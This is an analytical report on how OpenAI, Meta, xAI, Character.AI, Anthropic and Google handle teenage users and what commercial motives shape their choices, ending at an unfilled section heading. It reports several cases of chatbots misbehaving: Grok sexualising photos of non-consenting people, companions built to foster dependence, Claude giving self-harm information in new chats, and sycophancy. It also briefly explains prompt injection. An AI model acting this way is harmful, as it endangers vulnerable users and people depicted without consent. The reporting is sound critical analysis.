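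A classifier is probably more useful against sexual content than against emotional reliance. An explicit passage is easy to recognise by itself, but dependence can build up over hundreds of friendly messages, none of which would be flagged by a program that checks them one at a time. The larger fall was therefore in emotional reliance, where a second layer of protection is likely to help less.

### What the release shows about the pledge

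OpenAI has made at least one sacrifice for teenagers, because it does not show adverts on accounts it believes belong to under-18s. Common Sense Media saw none on its free accounts for 13-year-olds. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week and advertising income of about $2.50 per user each year, this costs OpenAI at most

100 million × $2.50 = $250 million a year.

That is a significant sum, though small beside quarterly revenue of about $10 billion. Showing adverts to children would also expose OpenAI to lawsuits, so the restriction may protect the company as well as teenagers. OpenAI promises the restriction in help articles but not in its legal terms.

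The October model was a harder test of the pledge. OpenAI knew that the model was worse than the previous one on two of its own measures of teenage safety, and it could have kept teenagers on the previous model until it had fixed the problem. Running an extra model takes computing power and staff time, but a company that puts safety before other goals would accept that. Unless the classifier makes up most of the difference, releasing the model to teenagers is hard to reconcile with the pledge. OpenAI could show whether it does by publishing scores with the classifier switched on.

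OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the lower scores, since no outsider could have calculated them. It also included a section on users under 18 in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released later in October.

ChatGPT's protections against explicit sexual role play worked best in Common Sense Media's test. OpenAI can refuse this kind of role play to teenagers without losing much business. It did less about ChatGPT's friendliness, which helps bring people back. Commercial interests could explain the difference, but the reason may also be technical, because engineers can define explicit content much more easily than excessive warmth.

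### Serving teenagers or excluding them

The main argument for serving teenagers is that they will use chatbots anyway. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used one, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT. If OpenAI banned teenagers but kept relying on the age people give at sign-up, many would claim to be adults. As the test with 19-year-olds' accounts shows, they would then get the adult version, with no parental alerts and possibly with adverts. Teenagers who now give their real age would lose the most.

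Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues that OpenAI should restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems. Common Sense Media, where he works, also wants the company to treat all users as underage until they prove otherwise. That would close the loophole, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to show an ID or a selfie to use the full product. Teenagers might also move to chatbots with weaker protections.

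OpenAI's second argument is that AI can help teenagers learn, especially those with nobody at home to ask. It cites research showing that students remember more when they retrieve and explain material themselves, and says its own early studies of tools like Study Mode are promising. The benefit depends heavily on how the product is designed. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided the harm. On this evidence, Study Mode is a good idea, but the button that bypasses it undermines the educational case for serving teenagers.

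Neither argument requires ChatGPT to be a confidant. It could help with schoolwork, decline personal conversations and refer teenagers to a person. But Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and an upset student may have nobody else to tell at midnight. Refusing to talk could also do harm, so OpenAI's decision to let ChatGPT discuss personal problems with teenagers is defensible if the crisis referrals and alerts work.

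### Is early habit worth money?

Critics often suspect technology companies of another motive, which is to acquire future customers. Someone who has used ChatGPT since age 13 will know how it works, may have years of conversations stored there, and could be reluctant to switch when they start earning. On this view, OpenAI can afford to lose money on them as teenagers.

The public evidence for this is indirect. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI gave American and Canadian college students two free months of its paid plan, which suggests it values young users enough to subsidise them. Later that year, a study of ChatGPT use that OpenAI published with academic economists found that users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. Neither fact shows that people who start at 13 are more loyal than people who start at 18, or that OpenAI kept teenagers as users for this reason.

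Teenagers also have some value to OpenAI now. They can buy subscriptions, and Common Sense Media's testers had paid plans on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless they or their parents opt out, as it does with adults' conversations. Settings for personalised adverts and marketing were on by default on the new teenage accounts, though no adverts appeared. ChatGPT often recommended products to 13-year-olds, with photos, prices and links to shops. OpenAI may have applied its adult defaults without much thought, so all this is weaker evidence of a plan to profit from children than it may first appear.

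By a rough calculation, getting teenagers into the habit of using ChatGPT is not worth much to OpenAI at today's prices. If using it as teenagers led an extra one in 20 of the 100 million under-18s to subscribe later, at $96 a year, that would bring in $480 million a year, or a little over 1% of OpenAI's current revenue. The one-in-20 figure is generous because many of them would have subscribed anyway.

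The commercial argument therefore depends on each user becoming far more valuable, as happened with social networks. In a 2018 email that American states later quoted in a lawsuit, a Meta employee estimated the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at roughly $270. At that value, 100 million teenagers would be worth $27 billion, though many of ChatGPT's teenage users live in countries where advertising earns much less. No comparable estimate from inside OpenAI has become public.

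## Meta and xAI offer companion chatbots to a mass audience

Companies design companion chatbots for an ongoing friendly or romantic relationship with the user. Meta calls its companions AI characters and offers them on its social networks and messaging apps, alongside its general assistant, Meta AI. xAI offers animated companions in the app for Grok, its chatbot, which it has also built into X. Both companies sell advertising on their networks, so they gain when a companion brings people back.

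Both companies also allowed sexual material and tightened their rules after it caused a public scandal. Meta eventually stopped teenagers from using its AI characters, while xAI first responded by charging for the feature that had caused the scandal.

### Meta's internal chatbot rules

Reuters (2025) revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI. According to Global News, which carried the Reuters report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

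Meta's rules let its chatbots engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations and call a child's body "a work of art", Jackson (2025) reported in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. The rules did prohibit chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

The document was also permissive on subjects unrelated to children. It let chatbots produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta therefore seems to have preferred loose rules in general, which makes the passages about children weaker evidence of a plan to attract teenagers.

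Meta confirmed that the document was real. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been uneven. Senator Edward Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, found it inexplicable that several departments had let such an error through. The 200-page document contained several bad examples, which reviewers were less likely to miss than a single one. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the removed passages.

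Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling content is different from the platform producing it. The distinction matters to Meta's business because American law largely protects social networks from liability for what their users post, but it is much less clear that this protection covers what a company's own chatbot writes.

### Meta withdraws its characters from teenagers

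Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance. In October 2025, it announced controls that would let parents block some or all AI characters and see the topics their children discussed. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not be able to switch off the Meta AI assistant.

Meta went further on 23 January 2026, when it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026). The suspension also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*). *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reported that the new characters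 would stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies.

Meta was rebuilding the characters for adults as well as teenagers, and a spokesperson said it did not want to build parental controls twice, according to The Verge Today's *Meta teens ai characters stop block new version*. That explains why Meta did not add controls to the old characters, but not why it stopped teenagers from using them in the meantime, since they had already been using them without those controls. Legal pressure fits the timing better, because New Mexico's trial of Meta over harm to children opened ten days later.

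The suspension probably did Meta little harm. Teenagers kept their Instagram accounts and the general assistant, which they can also confide in. Meta has since added protections to the assistant. Hutchinson (2026) reported in July that parents would receive alerts about chats on suicide or self-harm (*Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October, Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics of conversations but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). It is unclear whether Meta has released the new characters for teenagers.

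Meta is still pursuing young users of AI. Later in October, it launched Waddle World, an app in which children raise an AI pet, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*. The pet resembles a Tamagotchi, a 1990s electronic toy whose virtual pet died without frequent attention. If the Waddle World pet also needs frequent attention, children will have a reason to come back every day, although a cartoon pet is very different from a chatbot that flirts.

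### What the courts ordered

On 6 August 2026, a New Mexico judge imposed the strictest known limit on Meta's chatbots. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to prevent under-18s in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

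Chatbots were a small part of the case, and only one of the judgment's 79 findings of fact mentions them. After spending much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, Meta expressed surprise that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. The judge was unimpressed by this defence and ruled that Meta should have expected such misuse.

He declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay in Meta's feeds, partly because of free-speech law and the legal protection for platforms, and partly because a rule imposed on only one company could damage it unfairly. He did not apply those objections to the chatbot ban, which is consistent with Douek's distinction.

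The ban may take years to have any effect. PBS reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the new measures and planned to appeal. It is also unclear whether the ban covers WhatsApp, where Meta's chatbots are available. The judge wrote that his orders did not apply to WhatsApp, but the chatbot ban itself does not name any app.

On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). PPC Land put the guaranteed minimum of the main settlement at $12.1 billion. New Mexico's attorney general complained that the national deal did not directly ban romantic chatbot conversations with minors (Gioino, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

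The states could still act over chatbots. The settlement preserves claims from investigations that Colorado's attorney general identified in a letter, which is not attached to the judgment. On the day of the settlement, he said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

Meta will pay over ten years, so the two agreements will cost it at most about $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of its 2025 revenue. Harvard researchers estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from American users aged 13 to 17. If that estimate is roughly right, Meta can pay for both agreements and still earn a lot from teenagers.

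The required limits on use may cost Meta more than the payments, since less time on Instagram means fewer adverts. Meta must cap teenagers' daily use at two hours by default. The cap will fall to one hour if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, according to *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026). Meta (2026) argued that the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube joined in. This is partly true, because teenagers can easily switch apps, but applying the same limits to TikTok and YouTube would also stop them from gaining the hours that Meta gives up.

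### Is Meta's engagement motive documented?

The evidence is strong for Meta's social networks. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. An internal presentation from 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time spent, and another from 2023 described the ranking of teenagers' content as "especially driven by engagement terms". The two presentations show what Meta was willing to do with teenagers, but because they concern feeds and notifications, they don't show why Meta wrote its chatbot rules.

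Internal messages about chatbots became public in the same case in January 2026. Reuters reported that Meta's head of child-safety policy had objected in 2024 to romantic characters that posed as minors. According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted looser rules for companions than staff had proposed, and wanted to defend them as a matter of choice and free expression. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI team's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

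But one employee also wrote in the messages that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused New Mexico of selecting documents to give a false picture.

No one in the reported messages says that looser rules would bring in more money. The most direct evidence of a link comes from current and former employees, who told Reuters in August 2025 that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on his instructions.

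Zuckerberg has also described the market in public, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which adverts they see in most countries.

Zuckerberg's wish for fewer restrictions is therefore well documented, but the claim that he wanted this in order to increase engagement rests mainly on accounts from anonymous employees. Engagement is still the most plausible motive, given how Meta earns its money. A sincere belief that adults should choose for themselves could explain the looser rules for adults, but not the refusal to let parents turn the chatbots off.

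### Grok's companions

xAI launched its first companions in July 2025, initially for subscribers who paid $30 a month. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation. Users could raise her affection score by talking to her, and a high enough score unlocked sexual content. Her instructions, which users extracted and published, told her to behave like a jealous girlfriend. Apple's App Store rated Grok as suitable from the age of 12 at the time.

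In January 2026, Common Sense Media called Grok one of the worst chatbots it had tested. It found that the mode for children did not work reliably, that the app sent notifications inviting users to resume conversations, and that daily streaks unlocked clothes and relationship upgrades for the companions. The notifications and streaks encourage frequent use, and a company that cared only about the quality of conversations would have little reason to add them.

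The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people spend talking to Grok. It also reported that xAI had asked staff to agree to work with sexual material, and that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The report relies partly on former employees, but the engagement measure it describes is specific, and nothing equally specific has emerged about Meta's AI characters.

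### The sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the network with Grok, without permission from the person who posted it. Users began asking Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times counted about 312,000 Grok images in the nine days before Musk joined in by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini, and 4.4 million in the nine days after.

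Three groups measured what the images showed:

| Who measured | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images over nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | A sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images over 11 days | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, and about 23,000 of these appeared to show children |
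| AI Forensics, a research group in Paris | 20,000 images from the last week of December | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |

The first two estimates differ mainly because the Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition that included men and children. Its figure for children rests on a small number of cases:

23,000 ÷ 4.6 million × 20,000 = 100 images in the sample.

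The figure is based on 100 cases, so chance alone could make it wrong by about 20% either way, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 18,000 to 28,000. The group also did not examine users' requests, so it could not say how many pictures began as photographs of real people, or how many of those people had agreed. But many of the victims were clearly real, including celebrities, politicians, ordinary women who had posted a photograph, and Ashley St. Clair, who is the mother of one of Musk's children and sued xAI.

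Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, because an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity. He also said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

### Did the paywall work as a safeguard?

On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling people on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The British prime minister's office said this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

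Charging for a tool can reduce abuse by deterring people who would misuse a free one on a whim and by making the remaining users easier to identify from their payment details. X cited the second effect when it said the limit would help hold abusers to account. The first effect was probably larger, since The New York Times found that the number of images fell sharply after the change.

But charging users does not change what the model will produce. Suppose the paywall stopped 95% of requests and the proportion of sexualised images stayed the same. The 3 million sexualised images in 11 days would fall to 150,000, or nearly 14,000 a day, all made by paying customers. X would also lose income each time it banned one of these customers.

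The paywall also didn't cover the edit button on X or Grok's separate app and website, where free users could still edit pictures. In August 2025, xAI had already used sexual content to sell subscriptions by giving paying users a "spicy" setting for images and videos. Limiting the setting to paying users did not make it safe, as a reporter for The Verge used it to make a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

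On 14 January, X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. X probably would not have needed the new rule if the paywall had worked. The paywall did reduce the number of images, but it mainly charged users for making them.

The new rule also worked poorly at first. Nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, often adding that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. It had mostly stopped posting such images publicly on X, which made the problem less visible but did not solve it. xAI answered Reuters' questions with its standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

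Regulators acted much faster than they had over Meta's chatbot rules, probably because anyone on X could see the images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations in January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in February. *AG Chronicles February 2026* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, links to a letter of concern to xAI from 35 state attorneys general. Since May 2026, American law has also required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. The law helps victims who find the images but doesn't stop chatbots from making them.

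### Character.AI gives up its teenage users

Character.AI, a much smaller company, had little to sell except conversations with AI characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after forming an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In October 2025, the company announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November and offer them tools for making stories and videos instead.

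Its chief executive said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, though the true share may have been higher because many teenagers lie about their age. Losing even 10% of users is significant for a company that depends on companionship, and he acknowledged that some users would leave. Meta, by comparison, suspended only one feature for teenagers, who could still use Instagram.

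Character.AI made its decision after several lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate proposal to ban AI companions for minors, so values are not a strong explanation for it. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, according to The American Bazaar. Character.AI had much less money than Meta to pay for years of litigation, so a few lawsuits could threaten its survival. Meta had more to gain from keeping teenagers and had the money to wait, and it suspended their access to its characters only when a trial was days away.

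## Anthropic keeps its own app for adults and sells mainly to businesses

Anthropic has long barred under-18s from its Claude app, so it never had to give up teenage users as Character.AI did. But it lets other companies build products for children on the same models. The age rule might reflect concern for young people, or it might cost Anthropic very little, since the company earns most of its money from businesses. The rule might also leave the difficult work of protecting children to Anthropic's customers.

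### The age rule and the checks behind it

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a minimum age of 18, or higher where local law requires it. The Miami Herald wrote that, for most people, this rule "lived in the fine print". New users have to confirm that they are old enough, and for years little else kept teenagers out.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a somewhat stricter system. If a user said in a conversation that they were under 18, software flagged the account for review, and Anthropic disabled it after confirming that the user was a minor. The company was also developing software to recognise subtler signs that a user might be under 18.

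According to its help page *Age assurance on Claude*, Anthropic now disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and emails the owner a link to Yoti, an outside age-checking company. The user can take a selfie from which Yoti estimates their age, photograph an identity document, or share proof of age from Yoti's own app. Anthropic restores the account if the user passes the check.

If Anthropic mistakes an adult for a teenager, that person loses access to Claude until an age check is complete, whereas OpenAI would still let them use a restricted version of ChatGPT. Anthropic therefore has a reason to act only on strong evidence, which would let more teenagers through. Its help page gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence it requires.

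By April 2026, Anthropic had also begun asking some users to prove who they were. Business Today (2026) reported a spokesperson as saying that this applied to a small number of cases of apparent fraud or abuse. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists broader purposes and includes use by under-18s among the reasons someone might lose their account after a check.

| | Age check | Identity check |
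|---|---|---|
| Outside company | Yoti | Persona |
| What prompts it | Signs that the user is under 18 | Apparent fraud or abuse, access to certain capabilities, or routine checks |
| What the user provides | A selfie, an identity document or proof from Yoti's app | A physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| What Anthropic can see | Whether the user passed | The verification records, for example to review an appeal |
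| When the outside company deletes the data | As soon as it has checked the user's age | Within limits that Anthropic sets |

Anthropic added both kinds of check to its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not the Team and Enterprise plans or its developer platform. Few minors are likely to have business accounts, since employers decide who gets one, but this doesn't fully explain the exemption because businesses can also commit fraud. Anthropic may check business customers in other ways under their contracts.

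### Rules for companies that serve children

Anthropic has let organisations build Claude into products for minors since June 2024. *Updating our Usage Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) gives tutoring and test preparation as examples of how AI can benefit younger users, but the permission also covers products outside education.

Anthropic sets out what it expects of these organisations in a separate set of guidelines:

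- They should add technical protections suited to their product, such as age verification, content filters, ways to monitor and report problems, and advice for children on safe use.
- They should use Anthropic's child-safety system prompt if the company provides one.
- They are responsible for obeying laws on child safety and privacy, such as the American law on collecting data from children under 13, and should state publicly that they do.
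- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI.

Anthropic itself audits compliance periodically, but the guidelines do not specify how often or whether it will publish the results.

It is also unclear how binding the guidelines are. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that products for minors "must comply" with them, and its *Child safety guidance for developers* calls them required safeguards. But the guidelines say that organisations "should" adopt the technical protections, and give the specific measures only as examples. If a firm has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the protections, Anthropic "may ask" it to do so, and may close its account if it refuses or the violations continue. A tutoring company with no age verification could apparently operate for years if Anthropic detected few violations.

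Some protections do not depend on the downstream firm. Anthropic monitors API use for sexual exploitation of children and reports it to the authorities. Its Usage Policy also bans erotic chats, even for adults, so a company can't use Claude to build a sexual companion like Grok's Ani. Makers of such companions would pay for API access, so Anthropic gives up some revenue by banning them.

### Teenagers who use Claude anyway

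In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 3% said in autumn 2025 that they used Claude. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, put the figures for Gemini and ChatGPT at 23% and 59%. There are about 21 million Americans of that age, so Claude had roughly

21 million × 0.03 = 630,000

teenage users in the United States alone. The rule had not kept teenagers out, though few used Claude compared with its rivals. Claude may simply have been less well known to them. The survey also took place before most of Anthropic's growth in 2026.

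Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers violations of all the company's policies, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it does not show how many minors Anthropic found.

Common Sense Media tested Claude in January and February 2026, using accounts for invented teenagers who had lied about their age. The resulting *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates Claude a "moderate" risk and praises its handling of crises. When testers showed signs of suicidal thoughts, Claude offered a helpline they could call or text from the app, and it persisted when they changed the subject. It told a tester who considered it a close friend that it couldn't really be one. Claude also had no streaks or push notifications to bring people back.

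The protections were much weaker across separate conversations. Claude refused to discuss harmful substances with testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, but gave detailed information when they opened a new chat and asked again. In another test, it explained how to hide scars before asking whether they came from self-harm. It also wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story.

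Anthropic's app excludes minors, so the most relevant finding is that Claude kept talking to testers even when there was substantial evidence that they were teenagers. It asked their age only sometimes. Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect more than four months after the tests ended, so the company may have since become better at keeping teenagers out.

Common Sense Media did not test the products that other companies build on Claude, so its rating does not cover the only products in which Anthropic allows minors to use its models.

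Anthropic's own tests from December 2025 also showed progress and problems. Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, responded appropriately in 86% of simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. In another test, Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic and measured how often the models corrected course. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, so the difference between the models is more informative than the rates themselves.

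Anthropic said it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Although Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, it evidently still faces some of the pressure to please users that led to OpenAI's mistake in April 2025.

### Why Anthropic excludes teenagers

Anthropic says it limits its app to adults because younger users face a heightened risk of harm from conversations with chatbots. The timing gives this explanation some support. Anthropic already had the rule in May 2024, five months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and more than a year before the Raine family sued OpenAI, so it wasn't just reacting to those lawsuits.

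But for a long time, users could satisfy the rule with little more than a click. Anthropic introduced stricter checks at a time when, according to the Miami Herald, new state and national laws were forcing technology companies to verify ages. Concern for young people may explain why Anthropic adopted the rule, but legal pressure better explains the stricter enforcement.

The rule is also very cheap. Suppose that Claude would otherwise be as popular with American teenagers as Gemini was in the Pew survey, and that one in 20 of them would pay $20 a month. Anthropic would then gain

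21 million × 0.23 × 0.05 × $240 = $58 million a year.

That is less than 0.1% of its third-quarter revenue projected over a full year. Even ten times as much, to allow for other countries, would be under 1%. Anthropic also avoids the cost of building a version for teenagers and some of the lawsuits that OpenAI faces. Excluding teenagers would therefore make commercial sense even for a company that didn't care about them, so the rule is weak evidence about Anthropic's values.

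Anthropic's guidance to developers says they are "best positioned" to address the risks of their products, which raises the suspicion that Anthropic is passing responsibility to downstream firms. That guidance is partly fair, because a tutoring company may know its pupils' ages and can talk to their parents and schools, while Anthropic sees only the text of the pupils' requests. Economists who study accident law often argue that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

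Some harms, though, are easier for Anthropic to prevent. Only Anthropic can retrain Claude so that it stops giving dangerous information after a warning, and a small start-up can't test the model as thoroughly as Common Sense Media did. Anthropic's audits may not catch the problems a start-up misses, because a child who becomes dependent on a friendly tutor hasn't broken any rule that Anthropic would detect.

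The best explanation for the overall pattern is that it cost Anthropic little revenue. Anthropic closed its own app to minors, who would have brought in little money there, and opened its API to businesses that wanted to serve them. A tutoring program with a narrow purpose is probably safer than an open-ended chatbot, so concern for children could justify some of this difference. But if that concern had been decisive, Anthropic would probably have limited the exception to such programs and clearly required the safeguards.

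### Google serves both children and businesses

A large enterprise business does not by itself lead a company to exclude children. Google's cloud division, which sells computing and AI to organisations, brought in well over $50 billion in 2025. That year, Google also began offering Gemini to children under 13 whose parents supervise their accounts through Family Link, its parental-control app.

Google already had many young users on YouTube, Android phones and school laptops, and a system for getting parents' consent, so adding Gemini was relatively easy. Keeping Gemini from children might have sent them to other chatbots. Anthropic had no comparable family products to protect or build on.

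Google's parental controls for Gemini are still fairly basic. Parents can allow Gemini or block it completely, though Google appears to be developing daily time limits (Oberoi, 2026, *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*). *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) reported in November that Gemini filtered its answers to children but could not alert their parents to worrying conversations. Google seemed to be working on such alerts, more than a year after OpenAI had introduced them.

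On 1 December, Google launched an assistant that lets parents adjust settings and ask about their children's screen time in ordinary language (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*). This may help parents who find the settings confusing, but it does not replace an alert about self-harm.

The table compares the three companies. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute lists the rating for Gemini alongside Claude's.

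| | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest users allowed in the developer's own app | 18 | Under 13, with parental supervision | 13 |
| American teenagers who used it in autumn 2025 | 3% | 23% | 59% |
| Common Sense Media's rating | Moderate risk | High risk, for use from kindergarten to the end of high school | Unacceptable risk, for ChatGPT for Teens |

The institute ran these tests at different times and sometimes in different ways, so the ratings give only a rough ranking. Even so, the chatbot that officially excludes teenagers received the best rating of the three for young users.

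Anthropic's business model may have contributed more to that result than its age rule. A company that doesn't sell adverts gains less from notifications, streaks and artificial friendship, and business customers have no use for them. Claude also doesn't generate photorealistic images or video, so it can't be used to make the kind of pictures Grok produced.

### What business buyers demand

Some argue that business customers reward safety because unsafe AI can cost them money. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, and the airline then refused him a partial refund. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A buyer in that position wants a model that is accurate, protects confidential information and resists misuse, and wants the supplier to share the cost if something goes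 wrong.

Contracts are good evidence of what buyers can obtain, since a promise in a contract can cost the seller money. Anthropic offers its consumer service "as is". The consumer terms limit what Anthropic owes a user to $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, and require users to cover certain losses that their use causes Anthropic. Businesses get more protection, and since January 2024 Anthropic has promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of Claude. It also does not train its models on their data by default, whereas consumers have to opt out.

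Insurance gives businesses another reason to ask for protection. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company that loses this cover must bear the risk itself or persuade its AI supplier to take on some of it. Specialist insurers have begun to offer such cover, sometimes after testing the AI system. If such testing becomes common, safer models will be cheaper to insure, and developers will have a direct financial reason to reduce the failures that insurers pay for.

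Buyers have also changed their behaviour after safety failures, though not always for long. Samsung barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023 after engineers put confidential source code into the chatbot. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X. Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, then dropped xAI from a planned agreement to supply federal agencies. But in September the agency announced a deal to provide Grok for 42 cents per organisation.

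Surveys are of limited help because investors in AI companies ran some of the best-known ones. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, found in 2025 that only 11% of the organisations it surveyed had changed their main AI supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. It concluded that performance mattered more than price. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers that year and found that security and cost had become more important to them. If most customers stay with their supplier, a developer can have a moderate safety failure without losing much business.

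### Protecting the buyer or the public

Even if businesses pay for safety, they do so mainly to protect themselves, though this sometimes protects others too. For example, a bank might demand that an AI system resist prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to make the system misbehave when it reads them. Such resistance protects customers' data as well as the bank's reputation.

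Other protections benefit only customers. Anthropic's promise to defend customers against copyright claims makes companies that use Claude worry less about being sued, but it does not reduce copying. Most buyers also have no reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risks.

Buyers can even make the public less safe. A developer may need to store conversations to detect misuse spread over many requests. If Anthropic lost sales in the third quarter because of data retention, as Mowshowitz suggested, buyers penalized it for a measure that might protect other people.

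Anthropic imposes some rules on its customers to protect other people. In 2025, its requirements for high-risk uses, such as legal, financial and employment decisions, covered only AI output that reached consumers. The policy in force since 12 November 2026 focuses instead on whether a recommendation concerns a particular person. An employer that uses Claude to screen job applicants must have a qualified person review Claude's recommendations and must tell the applicants that it used AI. Where the law allows, an insurer may let Claude approve a claim without such a review, but not reject one.

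Buyers' demands alone can't easily explain these rules, which make Claude slower and more expensive to use for the sake of people who don't pay Anthropic. The rules may also help Anthropic avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications and cites customers' feedback as one reason for its annual revisions. Anthropic would struggle to tell whether an employer's reviewer had read an application carefully or just clicked "approve".

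Buyers also want the most capable model, especially for programming, which can reward a developer for moving faster than its safety research. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards already in place. Its third-quarter revenue was still higher than its revenue for the whole first half of the year. Better models probably account for much of that growth. Some customers may have objected privately, but too few to stop sales from rising.

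## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's terms of use

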